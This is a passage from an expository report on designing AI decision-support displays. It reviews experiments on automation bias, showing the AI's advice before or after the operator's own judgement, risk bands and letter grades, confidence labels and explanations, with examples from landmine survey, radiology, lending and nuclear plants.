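The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a designer could reasonably choose whichever suits the work. However, participants were less accepting of them. They rated the designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses a display by asking staff which one they prefer could therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss the most errors. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking also improved more than those who did not, although the second group is presumably the one that needs the help.

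Professionals reacted in much the same way in the X-ray study, in which 11 of the veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output from the start and eight judged first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who judged first agreed 65% of the time. The difference came mostly from less important findings. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists looked harder at those regardless of what the AI showed.

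Judging first did not make these radiologists more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI's output in view and 90% without it, and the study had too few participants to establish such a small difference. On the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about, radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). This is the same pattern as with the meals, but much weaker.

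More worryingly, those who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its output, and when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds about 5% of the time. They found it useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the other group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work. In fact, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though times varied so widely that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

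An own-judgement-first display therefore fails when operators treat the AI's output as a formality. A low rate of revision suggests this, especially if operators also spend very little time on the output. It does not prove that anything is wrong, because good operators working with a poor system should rarely change their minds. But if the system is known to be better than the operators, as it was on most measures in this study, they are ignoring good advice. When the ranking comes first, the sign of failure is that operators agree with it just as readily on cases the system gets wrong. A list on request can fail in either direction, because some operators may never open it and others may open it before they have looked at anything else.

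As a compromise, Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output at once but asking for a written reason, or a colleague's opinion, when a radiologist disagrees with it on an important finding. This would make people take the advice more seriously. It would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, and people correct fewer wrong suggestions when a correction takes extra effort. Asking for a reason in a sample of important cases, whether or not the operator agrees with the AI, would avoid this difference in effort.

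### When time is short

A newer experiment tested how timing and haste interact. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people spend 20 minutes on logic puzzles, choosing medicines for sick aliens, with or without on-screen timers to hurry them. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise either a poorer but acceptable one or a wrong one. Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one.

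| | Time per puzzle | Average score | Followed the AI when it was not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry, advice first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No hurry, own answer first | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Hurried, advice first | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Hurried, own answer first | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Without the timers, the order made no significant difference, so the experiment only partly repeats the finding of Buçinca and colleagues. With the timers, people who answered before seeing the advice were much less likely to follow it when they should not have, but they took a third longer on each puzzle. The difference in average score was small enough to be due to chance.

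The extra time matters if cases are waiting. At these speeds, a hurried person who sees the advice first gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores 21.7 points, with 7.6 lost to poor or wrong answers. A person who answers first gets through about 22 puzzles, scores 16.6 and loses 5.2. Showing the advice first is worth more if

5.1 > 2.4k

where k is the harm from a lost point compared with the good from a point gained. The advice should come first as long as k is below about 2.1. In an emergency department where untreated patients deteriorate, that may well be so. In mine survey, declaring a dangerous field safe is far worse than leaving it for next month, so the slower method wins.

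People also seem to keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same people worked with timers in some five-minute blocks and without them in others. Once they had worked with a timer, they kept up much the same pace without one. An operator who learns to skim during a crisis may keep skimming on a quiet day, which is a reason to switch the display back to asking for the operator's own judgement first when the rush is over, rather than trusting people to slow down.

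Showing the advice only some of the time can also make people rely on it more when it appears. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, some participants got a random mixture of puzzles with the advice first, with their own answer first, and with no advice. Without time pressure, they relied on the AI more in the advice-first puzzles than people who always saw the advice first, which the study calls a scarcity effect. A designer who hides the ranking on some cases to keep operators in practice should therefore check how much they rely on it in the rest.

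Many operators could record their own judgement with less effort than these experiments required. A surveyor with forty squares could spend a minute on the records for each one and mark it as worrying or not before opening the ranking. This would take forty minutes out of two days and produce a list of disagreements to look into. This is harder with a radiology worklist, because the order of the queue already shows which scans the AI has ranked as urgent. The hospital can still keep the queue so that urgent patients don't wait longer, and hide the AI's marks on each image until the radiologist has read it, so that the marks don't direct the radiologist to a particular spot.

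### Keeping the two judgements independent

Having operators make their own judgement before they see the AI's protects only the operators' judgement. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 clinicians and an AI system that combined its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Clinicians were no more accurate when they went first (82%) than when the AI did (85%), though both groups were more accurate than clinicians using traditional resources (75%).

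The AI's answers may help explain why. It had instructions to reason independently, but when it went second it could see what the clinician had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A clinician who saw this agreement would naturally feel more certain, even though the AI had partly repeated the clinician's own diagnoses. Systems built on language models need to produce their ranking before they receive the operator's view, because instructing them to ignore it is evidently not enough.

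*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the advice altogether. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, that is the decision. Otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's conclusion. The researchers tested this method by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. The method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

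This is because people are stubborn once they have made up their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, which fits the behaviour of the veterinary radiologists. A second person who had not yet taken a position sided with the correct AI 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, however, which is when automation bias matters, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who already had their own answer when they saw wrong advice usually kept that answer, while the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Separate judgements were still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and they gained 10.4 points on those cases. Weighted by frequency, that is a gain of 8.0 points against a loss of 2.7. The advantage would disappear if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong did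 about three times as much harm as other mistakes. A system whose errors are mostly false alarms would probably stay below that threshold, but one whose errors are mostly missed mines could easily exceed it.

The method also needs a second person for between 22% and 49% of cases, and it depends on people being good at the task. It did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations when people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a task at which they were barely better than chance. Where the staff are available, Berger and colleagues suggest giving the deciding vote to the most skilled, since they would see only the disputed cases. But they would never see a hazard that both the first person and the AI had missed, because those two would agree that nothing was there.

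## Replacing raw scores with letter grades or bands

The designer of a priority list has to decide what to print beside each case. The simplest choice is the model's own score, such as 0.83. Many designers instead use bands, which are a few ordered categories such as the letters A to E. Bands are quick to read because they show where a case falls in the list. A surveyor who sees 0.83 beside a map square has to know whether that is high for this list, while an A or a patch of red shows that the square is in the top group.

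Bands also avoid false precision. A list that gives one square 0.83 and another 0.81 implies that the first is more dangerous, but retraining the model on slightly different records could easily reverse their order. Deminers would have to check roughly 1,350 squares scoring about 0.83 to establish that such squares hold mines 83% of the time, give or take two percentage points. Few programmes will ever have that many.

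### What a band hides

RiskRecon, a Mastercard service that rates companies' cybersecurity from 0 to 10, also gives each company a letter grade. According to Mastercard's *Risk Assessment*, scores from 7.0 to 8.4 earn a B and scores from 5.5 to 6.9 a C. A company with a 7.0 therefore gets the same grade as one with an 8.4, but a different grade from one with a 6.9. F covers everything below 4.0, about two fifths of the scale.

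Operators react to the boundaries between bands. The veterinary radiologists who neglected findings just below the cut-off for a red triangle could see the exact scores. An operator who sees only letters can't tell that a case narrowly missed the higher band.

Differences within a band matter when the operator does not have time to read all of it. Suppose band A holds 100 records, 17 of them real hazards, and the operator has time for 20. An operator who picks records at random will find 3.4 hazards on average. If sorting by score would have put eight hazards among the first 20 records, the operator finds 4.6 fewer on average by picking at random. Sorting each band by score avoids this loss without displaying the scores.

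A low grade can also look like an all-clear. A green square only ranks below the others, but people may take the colour to mean that it has no mines. Letters can confuse people because they have no fixed direction. In RiskRecon, as at school, A is the best grade, while on a priority list A usually marks the most urgent cases. A letter is no more reliable than the model behind it, and the wrong suggestions that misled experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were categories too.

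### Five risk levels for landmines in Afghanistan

*Desk-AId* (Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates the risk of landmines from data such as elevation and distance to roads, buildings and waterways. The system supports the desk assessment, in which experts study maps and records before anyone visits an area. Its model estimates the probability of a hazard at each point on a map, which shows that probability as one of five colours.

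It would be natural to read a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance of mines, but that is probably far too high. The researchers trained their models on equal numbers of mined points and points they presumed clear. Balanced data help a model learn what sets the two apart, but they also lead it to expect mines at every second point. In one of the two areas that the researchers held back for testing, a remote region of 360 square kilometres, only 9% of points were mined. If the scores were right for the training data, a score s in that region corresponds to a probability p, where

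p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × 0.09 / 0.91

Applying this to the system's four cut-offs gives the last column of the table.

| Risk level | Colour | Model's score | Estimated chance of mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Blue | Below 0.1 | Below 1.1% |
| Low | Green | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1% to 2.4% |
| Medium | Yellow | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.4% to 6.2% |
| High | Orange | 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.2% to 12.9% |
| Very high | Red | Above 0.6 | Above 12.9% |

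These estimates are rough because they assume that mines relate to roads, slopes and buildings the same way there as in the rest of the country. Still, they suggest that a green point could have a 1 in 50 chance of holding a mine, and few farmers would consider that risk low.

At the other end of the scale, one model, XGB, put 71% of observations in this region in the top two levels, orange and red. Only 9% of points were mined, so at most about one in eight of the orange and red points could have held mines. Cirillo and colleagues warn that following such a map could quickly use up the resources for mine action. A surveyor would need some other way to choose where to go. The same cut-offs worked better with a random forest model, whose high-risk areas lay mainly around the known contamination, although both models did badly in the southeast of the region.

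The researchers chose the cut-offs empirically, and they cite earlier studies that left it to mine action experts to set the thresholds for a working system. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but a five-colour map looks finished, and a surveyor cannot tell from the colours that the boundaries are provisional.

### The hazard rate beside the letter

An operator can judge what a grade means if the screen also shows how often cases with that grade turned out to be hazards. Suppose the designer divides the hypothetical list of 1,000 records, 20 of them hazards, into three grades.

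| Grade | Records | Hazards | Hazard rate | Share of all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 17 | 17%, or about 1 in 6 | 85% |
| B | 200 | 2 | 1%, or 1 in 100 | 10% |
| C | 700 | 1 | 0.14%, or 1 in 700 | 5% |

A record graded A is 17 times as likely to be a hazard as one graded B, and a B is seven times as likely as a C. An operator who sees only the letters can't know this, because the grades look evenly spaced.

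Knowing the rate also prepares operators for false alarms. Most A records are harmless, and an operator who reads five of them has a 39% chance of finding no hazard. Someone who expects one hazard in six won't find this surprising, but someone who took A to mean "almost certainly dangerous" might stop trusting the grade even though the list is working correctly.

At the bottom of the list, "1 in 700" is harder to mistake for "safe" than a C is. The rate also lets the operator weigh the effort of checking. If a careful reading reveals 70% of hazards, the operator has to read 1,000 C records for each hazard found. Mastercard states that companies with an F from RiskRecon suffer breaches more often than those with an A, but it gives no rate for any grade, so a customer can't tell whether the step from B to C deserves attention.

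The rate for band C is uncertain because it is based on a single hazard. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.8%, so the true rate could be nearly as high as the 1% measured for B. Even when a thorough check of n cases finds no hazards, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which for 700 records is 0.43%, or 1 in 233.

The check has to be thorough. If operators skim the C records and notice only a fifth of the hazards, the recorded hazard rate will be a fifth of the true rate, and printing it beside the letter will encourage them to skim even more.

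### Alarms with more than two levels

No published experiment seems to have had deminers work with the same list in both letter grades and raw scores. But researchers have tested likelihood alarms, which sort alerts into levels by how probable a real fault is. An ordinary alarm is only on or off, and if it is often wrong, people start to ignore it.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared the two kinds of alarm system with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm system had flagged. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each system flagged 68 and showed green for the rest. The systems differed only in how they divided up the alerts.

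| System | Colour of alert | Alerts | Share that were real faults | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with the on-off alarm and the fewest with the four-level alarm. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems, and missed faults are usually the more dangerous error.

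The lowest alert level explains part of this. About six of the 34 yellow alerts in the four-level system were for faulty containers, but students acted on only one of the 34. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated yellow like green and reduced the four levels to two.

Ignoring yellow alerts was the right choice in this experiment. A missed fault and an unnecessary repair each lost a student two points, and students could not inspect a container before deciding, so an alert with an 18% chance of being right was not worth acting on. The researchers had also told them the true rate for each colour after a practice session. Surveyors would therefore not necessarily ignore an 18% chance of mines. But the result suggests that people turn a graded scale into a choice between acting and not acting, and a designer needs to know which levels they will act on.

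Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested alarms with three, four and five levels on 48 participants. Participants made a higher share of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five levels were not significantly better than four.

A later experiment raises doubts about even the fourth level. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) added an on-off alarm with a higher threshold, which went off only when the evidence for a fault was stronger. Such an alarm fails to signal more real faults than the other systems do, but people using it missed the fewest faults overall, presumably because they took its alerts more seriously. They also told faults from false alarms better than people using the usual on-off alarm. So did people using the four-level system, but not those using the three-level one.

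The students' results are not enough to show that a mine map should flag fewer squares, because the students could only act on an alert or ignore it, while a surveyor can also open the file or telephone a village. Still, a designer who plans to use five letter grades should have a reason to think they will work better than two.

### Bands compared with numbers

The closest comparison of bands with raw scores comes from lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse real but simplified loan applications. One group saw an AI's exact probability that the applicant would repay. Three groups saw only whether that probability was above a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group. A fifth group had no AI.

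Specialists who saw only whether the probability was above 50% made the right decision more often than any other group. Their accuracy was six percentage points higher than that of specialists without AI. Compared with specialists who saw the exact figure, they were four points more accurate and about 7% faster. Splitting the scale at 30% or 70% worked less well, so the benefit depended on where the boundary was as well as on having two bands.

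A band can improve decisions even though it gives less information than a score. A specialist who sees a 55% chance of repayment might refuse the loan out of caution, although approving it is the better bet. The message "above 50%" groups that applicant with much stronger ones, so the specialist is more likely to approve. The boundary belongs at 50% because specialists earned the same bonus for every correct decision. If a bad loan cost nine times as much as a lost customer, the bank should approve only above 90%. In a mine survey, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so the boundary for "treat as suspect" belongs at a very low probability.

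The bands worked by bringing people's decisions closer to what the AI's score implied. This was safe in the experiment because the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing useful to the score. But a surveyor who has just heard about an explosion has information that the model lacks. In that situation, a display that makes people follow the model more closely could raise average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors.

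In another task, the format seems to have made little difference. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether images showed blast cells (immature blood cells). Between the first and third phases, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.9% in the group whose AI gave categories, and from 70.3% to 73.9% in the group whose AI gave its original probabilities. The difference between the two gains was small enough to be chance.

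### Showing how confident the system is

The system can give a square of land a hazard score of 0.5 because half of a thousand similar squares in its data were mined, or because the square is unlike anything in its data. Some displays therefore also show how confident the system is in each score, often using a separate set of bands.

Pilots in a simulator benefited from such a display. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also received continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who received these updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.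 They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The result makes sense because a pilot can't use an overall figure to judge whether to believe the aid in a particular case. But it depends on the aid's confidence rating being lower when the aid is more likely to be wrong. If the rating isn't lower in those cases, displaying it can do harm.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* how strongly a confidence label can sway people. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time.

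When the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. It rose by only two points when the confidence label was misleading. High confidence made people more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, scoring 0.46 on the study's index of this tendency, compared with 0.14 for low confidence. But low confidence also led people to reject far more of the AI's correct answers.

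The label was too inaccurate to justify much of this influence. It correctly indicated whether the AI was right on only eight of the 15 puzzles marked high or low, barely better than chance. Participants also rated the advice as more useful when the AI's confidence was high, and this affected their ratings more than whether the confidence was justified.

Fregosi and colleagues describe these as effects of good and bad calibration, but they judged calibration one puzzle at a time. A calibrated system should be right in three out of ten answers that it gives with 30% confidence, and they would have counted each of those correct answers as a miscalibration. All participants also had the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles.

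An earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), came closer to comparing whole systems. In it, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for one group (calibrated), 80% for another (overconfident) and 60% for a third (underconfident). With the overconfident AI, the rate at which people adopted wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of that group noticed the overconfidence. People with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group with the calibrated AI.

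In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during a training phase. About three quarters now recognised the problem. People using the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often but rejected its correct advice more often, so their results did not improve. A warning that "this system tends to overstate its confidence" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the figures.

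People can learn to correct for a biased system under favourable conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people only an AI's stated confidence and had them judge 50 times whether it was right, telling them the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Most people learned equally well with an underconfident AI. But when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

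The researchers describe how people interpret the AI's confidence with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence the AI states and v is the chance the person gives it of being right. The number b stands for general trust in the AI, and w for how much the person's belief changes with the stated confidence. Someone who takes the AI at its word has a b of 0 and a w of 1. At the start, the average b was about 0.6, so people thought an AI with 50% confidence was about 65% likely to be right. After each round, b changes by

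α(g − v)

where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the person's speed of learning. The larger the surprise, the larger the correction. With the overconfident AI, average b had fallen to −1.9 by the end.

Surveyors can't learn this way without g, which they seldom get for low-graded squares. They could therefore learn from experience what an A means but keep their initial assumptions about a D. Li and Steyvers expect that learning would be harder when feedback is delayed or missing.

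### A procedure for setting bands

The evidence is too thin to prescribe a standard set of letters, but it supports a way of arriving at one.

1. List what operators can do with a case, and start with one band for each action. If they would treat C and D alike, merge them. Three or four bands are a sensible starting point. A fifth should have to prove its worth in a test with operators.

2. Convert the scores into real frequencies, using cases from the kind of place where the operators will work. A model that learned from equal numbers of mined and clear points needs a correction like the one above, followed by a check against what deminers actually found.

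3. Place each boundary where the better action changes. Suppose that reading a record costs one unit of effort and reveals 70% of hazards, that a site visit costs 50 and reveals 95%, and that missing a hazard is as bad as 10,000 units. Reading is better than skipping when the chance of a hazard is above 1/(0.7 × 10,000), or 0.014%. A visit is better than a reading when the chance is above 49/(0.25 × 10,000), or about 2%. In the invented list, A records would on average deserve a visit, while B and C records would both deserve a reading. B and C need separate letters only if operators have to know which to read first.

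4. Keep the budget out of the boundaries. If more cases deserve a visit than the teams can manage, leave them in the top band and sort them by score. Raising the boundary would make some of them look less dangerous merely because money is short. If most cases end up in the top two bands, as they did with XGB, go back to the second step and find out whether the scores are too high.

5. Count the checked cases in each band before printing a rate. To write "fewer than 1 in 1,000" beside the lowest grade, a designer needs about 3,000 thoroughly checked cases without a hazard. When two neighbouring bands have too few cases to show that their rates differ, merge them or print a range.

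6. Write the action and the rate beside the letter, for example "A: visit first, about 1 in 6 was a hazard" and "C: read last, about 1 in 700 was a hazard". Avoid "safe", and avoid green for the lowest band. Words such as "high" need a figure too. Fregosi and colleagues chose words over percentages because one study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. That is an equally good reason not to use the word alone. Cases close to a boundary can carry a note such as "B, close to A".

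7. Give cases with too little information a separate mark outside the scale. Cirillo and colleagues point out that land beyond the confirmed hazardous areas is often unsurveyed and may be either mined or safe. A low score there may reflect only a lack of records. Decide in advance what counts as too little, such as no survey nearby, missing inputs or terrain unlike any in the training data.

The last mark, for squares with few records, needs its own action, such as an interview with residents, or operators will read it as "ignore". It should replace a low grade, because so few records can't justify one. A square with a high score and few records should keep its A and also carry the mark, since a lack of records is no reason to visit it later.

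## Explaining a priority in its context

A letter grade and a hazard rate describe a group of cases, so they can't show an operator that one case in the group is an exception. A contextual explanation describes what a particular case's priority is based on, what contradicts it and what information the system lacked. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice, although designers often add them hoping that operators will notice when the system is wrong.

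### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four kinds of information. Suppose a monitoring system at a power station puts cooling-water pump 2 at the top of the maintenance list because its bearing seems to be failing.

| Kind of explanation | What the screen shows for pump 2 |
|---|---|
| Inputs that drove the score | Vibration has risen 40% since Monday and accounts for most of the score |
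| Similar past cases | Of 12 earlier alerts like this one, nine were worn bearings and three were loose vibration sensors |
| Evidence for and against | For: vibration is up. Against: bearing temperature and motor current are normal |
| The system's limits in this case | The oil-pressure sensor has been offline since Sunday. The system does not use the maintenance log, which has a new entry for this pump |

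Now suppose the bearing is fine, and a technician who refitted the vibration sensor on Monday left it loose. The first row accurately describes how the system reached its score, but it only makes the alert more convincing. The past cases at least raise the possibility of a loose sensor. The normal temperature is a better clue, because a failing bearing usually heats up. After reading the note on the system's limits, the operator can check the log, where the technician's entry provides the likely explanation.

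Researchers have often tested the first kind, probably because software can produce it from the model alone. Examples include highlighted words and heatmaps on medical images. The feature weights that RELand's partners wanted for explaining decisions to communities also belong here, though they describe the model as a whole. The other kinds require good records, a second source of data or someone who knows what the model lacks.

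### Explanations that make people agree

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested AI explanations with 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

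Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer highlighted. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the positive words highlighted may not get to the complaint. On the book reviews, highlights instead improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about five points, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

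Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported each of the two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The second set of highlights may have made them doubt the AI without helping them find the right answer.

Earlier studies reported better results, but in those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people identified fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood its reasons.

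Visual explanations did not solve the problem for medical staff. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Half saw an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The other half also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray areas behind each rating. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

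| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are measured from an accuracy of 73% without AI. With the biased models, the heatmap's small advantage could be due to chance. Its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not prove that heatmaps are useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than without AI.

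The heatmaps did contain a clue. For patients over 80, they highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, realise that the model was using them as a sign of age, and conclude that its rating was worthless, which is a lot to expect of someone who is trying to diagnose a patient.

Heatmaps also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

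### When checking is easier than redoing the task

Explanations did help in an experiment where they made the AI's mistakes easy to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. They have little reason to check if reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. For example, an explanation of an answer about a text can take as long to read as the text.

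To test this, the researchers gave people mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was right. An AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Solving such a maze is hard, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly easy. Further studies supported this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. One of the harder formats was a written list of moves such as "left, up, right", which people had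 to trace on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

In a maze, no unbroken route leads to a wrong exit, so any complete explanation of a wrong answer must contain a visible mistake. An explanation of a wrong priority usually need not contain one. For example, the monitoring system can give several true reasons for inspecting pump 2 even though its bearing is fine.

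The form of an explanation also has to suit the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles, in which students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each task. On the visual puzzles, students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while students shown the probability of each option corrected 38%. The differences between formats were not quite statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations did best.

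| Shown with the AI's answer to LSAT questions | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This result is encouraging because students became better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument more easily with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. The expert explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, one of whom wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A mistake may be harder to spot in such an argument than in a language model's own faulty reasoning.

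The evidence is limited because each group had only 20 students and the two tasks used different AI models. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

### Operators of uninhabited vehicles

In human-factors research, transparency means information about how an automated system reached its advice and what it predicts will happen. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose one of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, then allow for conditions such as rain. An automated recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

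On half of the missions, the screen also showed the recommender's calculations as bar charts. Symbols above the bars marked the conditions included in the calculations. If a calculation left out rain on one vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. The students could therefore find the mistake without repeating the whole calculation.

With the charts, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. The charts made them more likely to agree with any advice, and overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. A missing symbol is much harder to notice than a line through a wall, because the student has to compare two parts of the screen to find it. Some charts also contained mistakes too small to make the advice wrong, so students who found one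 still had to work out whether it mattered.

The same experiment tested labels that marked the recommender's advice as "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). Students rejected more of the less confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the charts more closely, but they found no sign that the labels and charts worked better together.

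Related experiments had similar results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments with this kind of task. More transparency made people more likely to accept correct advice, but did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a broader meta-analysis in which transparency made people faster and more accurate but also more dependent on automation.

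Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether people would use the charts better if they could choose when to see them. In two new experiments, participants opened the charts on 39% and 43% of missions. They opened them more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the researchers had labelled it high-risk and attached a larger penalty to mistakes. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened them. Having the choice did not make people more accurate. One problem may be that a mission can look easy because the recommender has failed to account for something, so nothing prompts the operator to look further.

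The participants were students, and real operators often have other tasks at the same time. Still, the experiments give reason not to judge a display by average accuracy, speed or trust, because all three can improve while operators catch no more of the system's mistakes.

### Two designs for nuclear plants

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, control room operators face a flood of alarms and have to decide which of many written procedures applies. An AI system can suggest a diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis could lead them to the wrong procedure. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display for checking such suggestions.

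The most likely fault and its procedure number appear in a yellow panel. Selecting it opens a list of other candidates with the AI's confidence in each. A diagram of the plant colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and another panel shows how long the operators have before the reactor shuts down automatically. Below these, a table marks each condition for entering the procedure as true or false. Operators can select any item to see the current readings and how they have changed.

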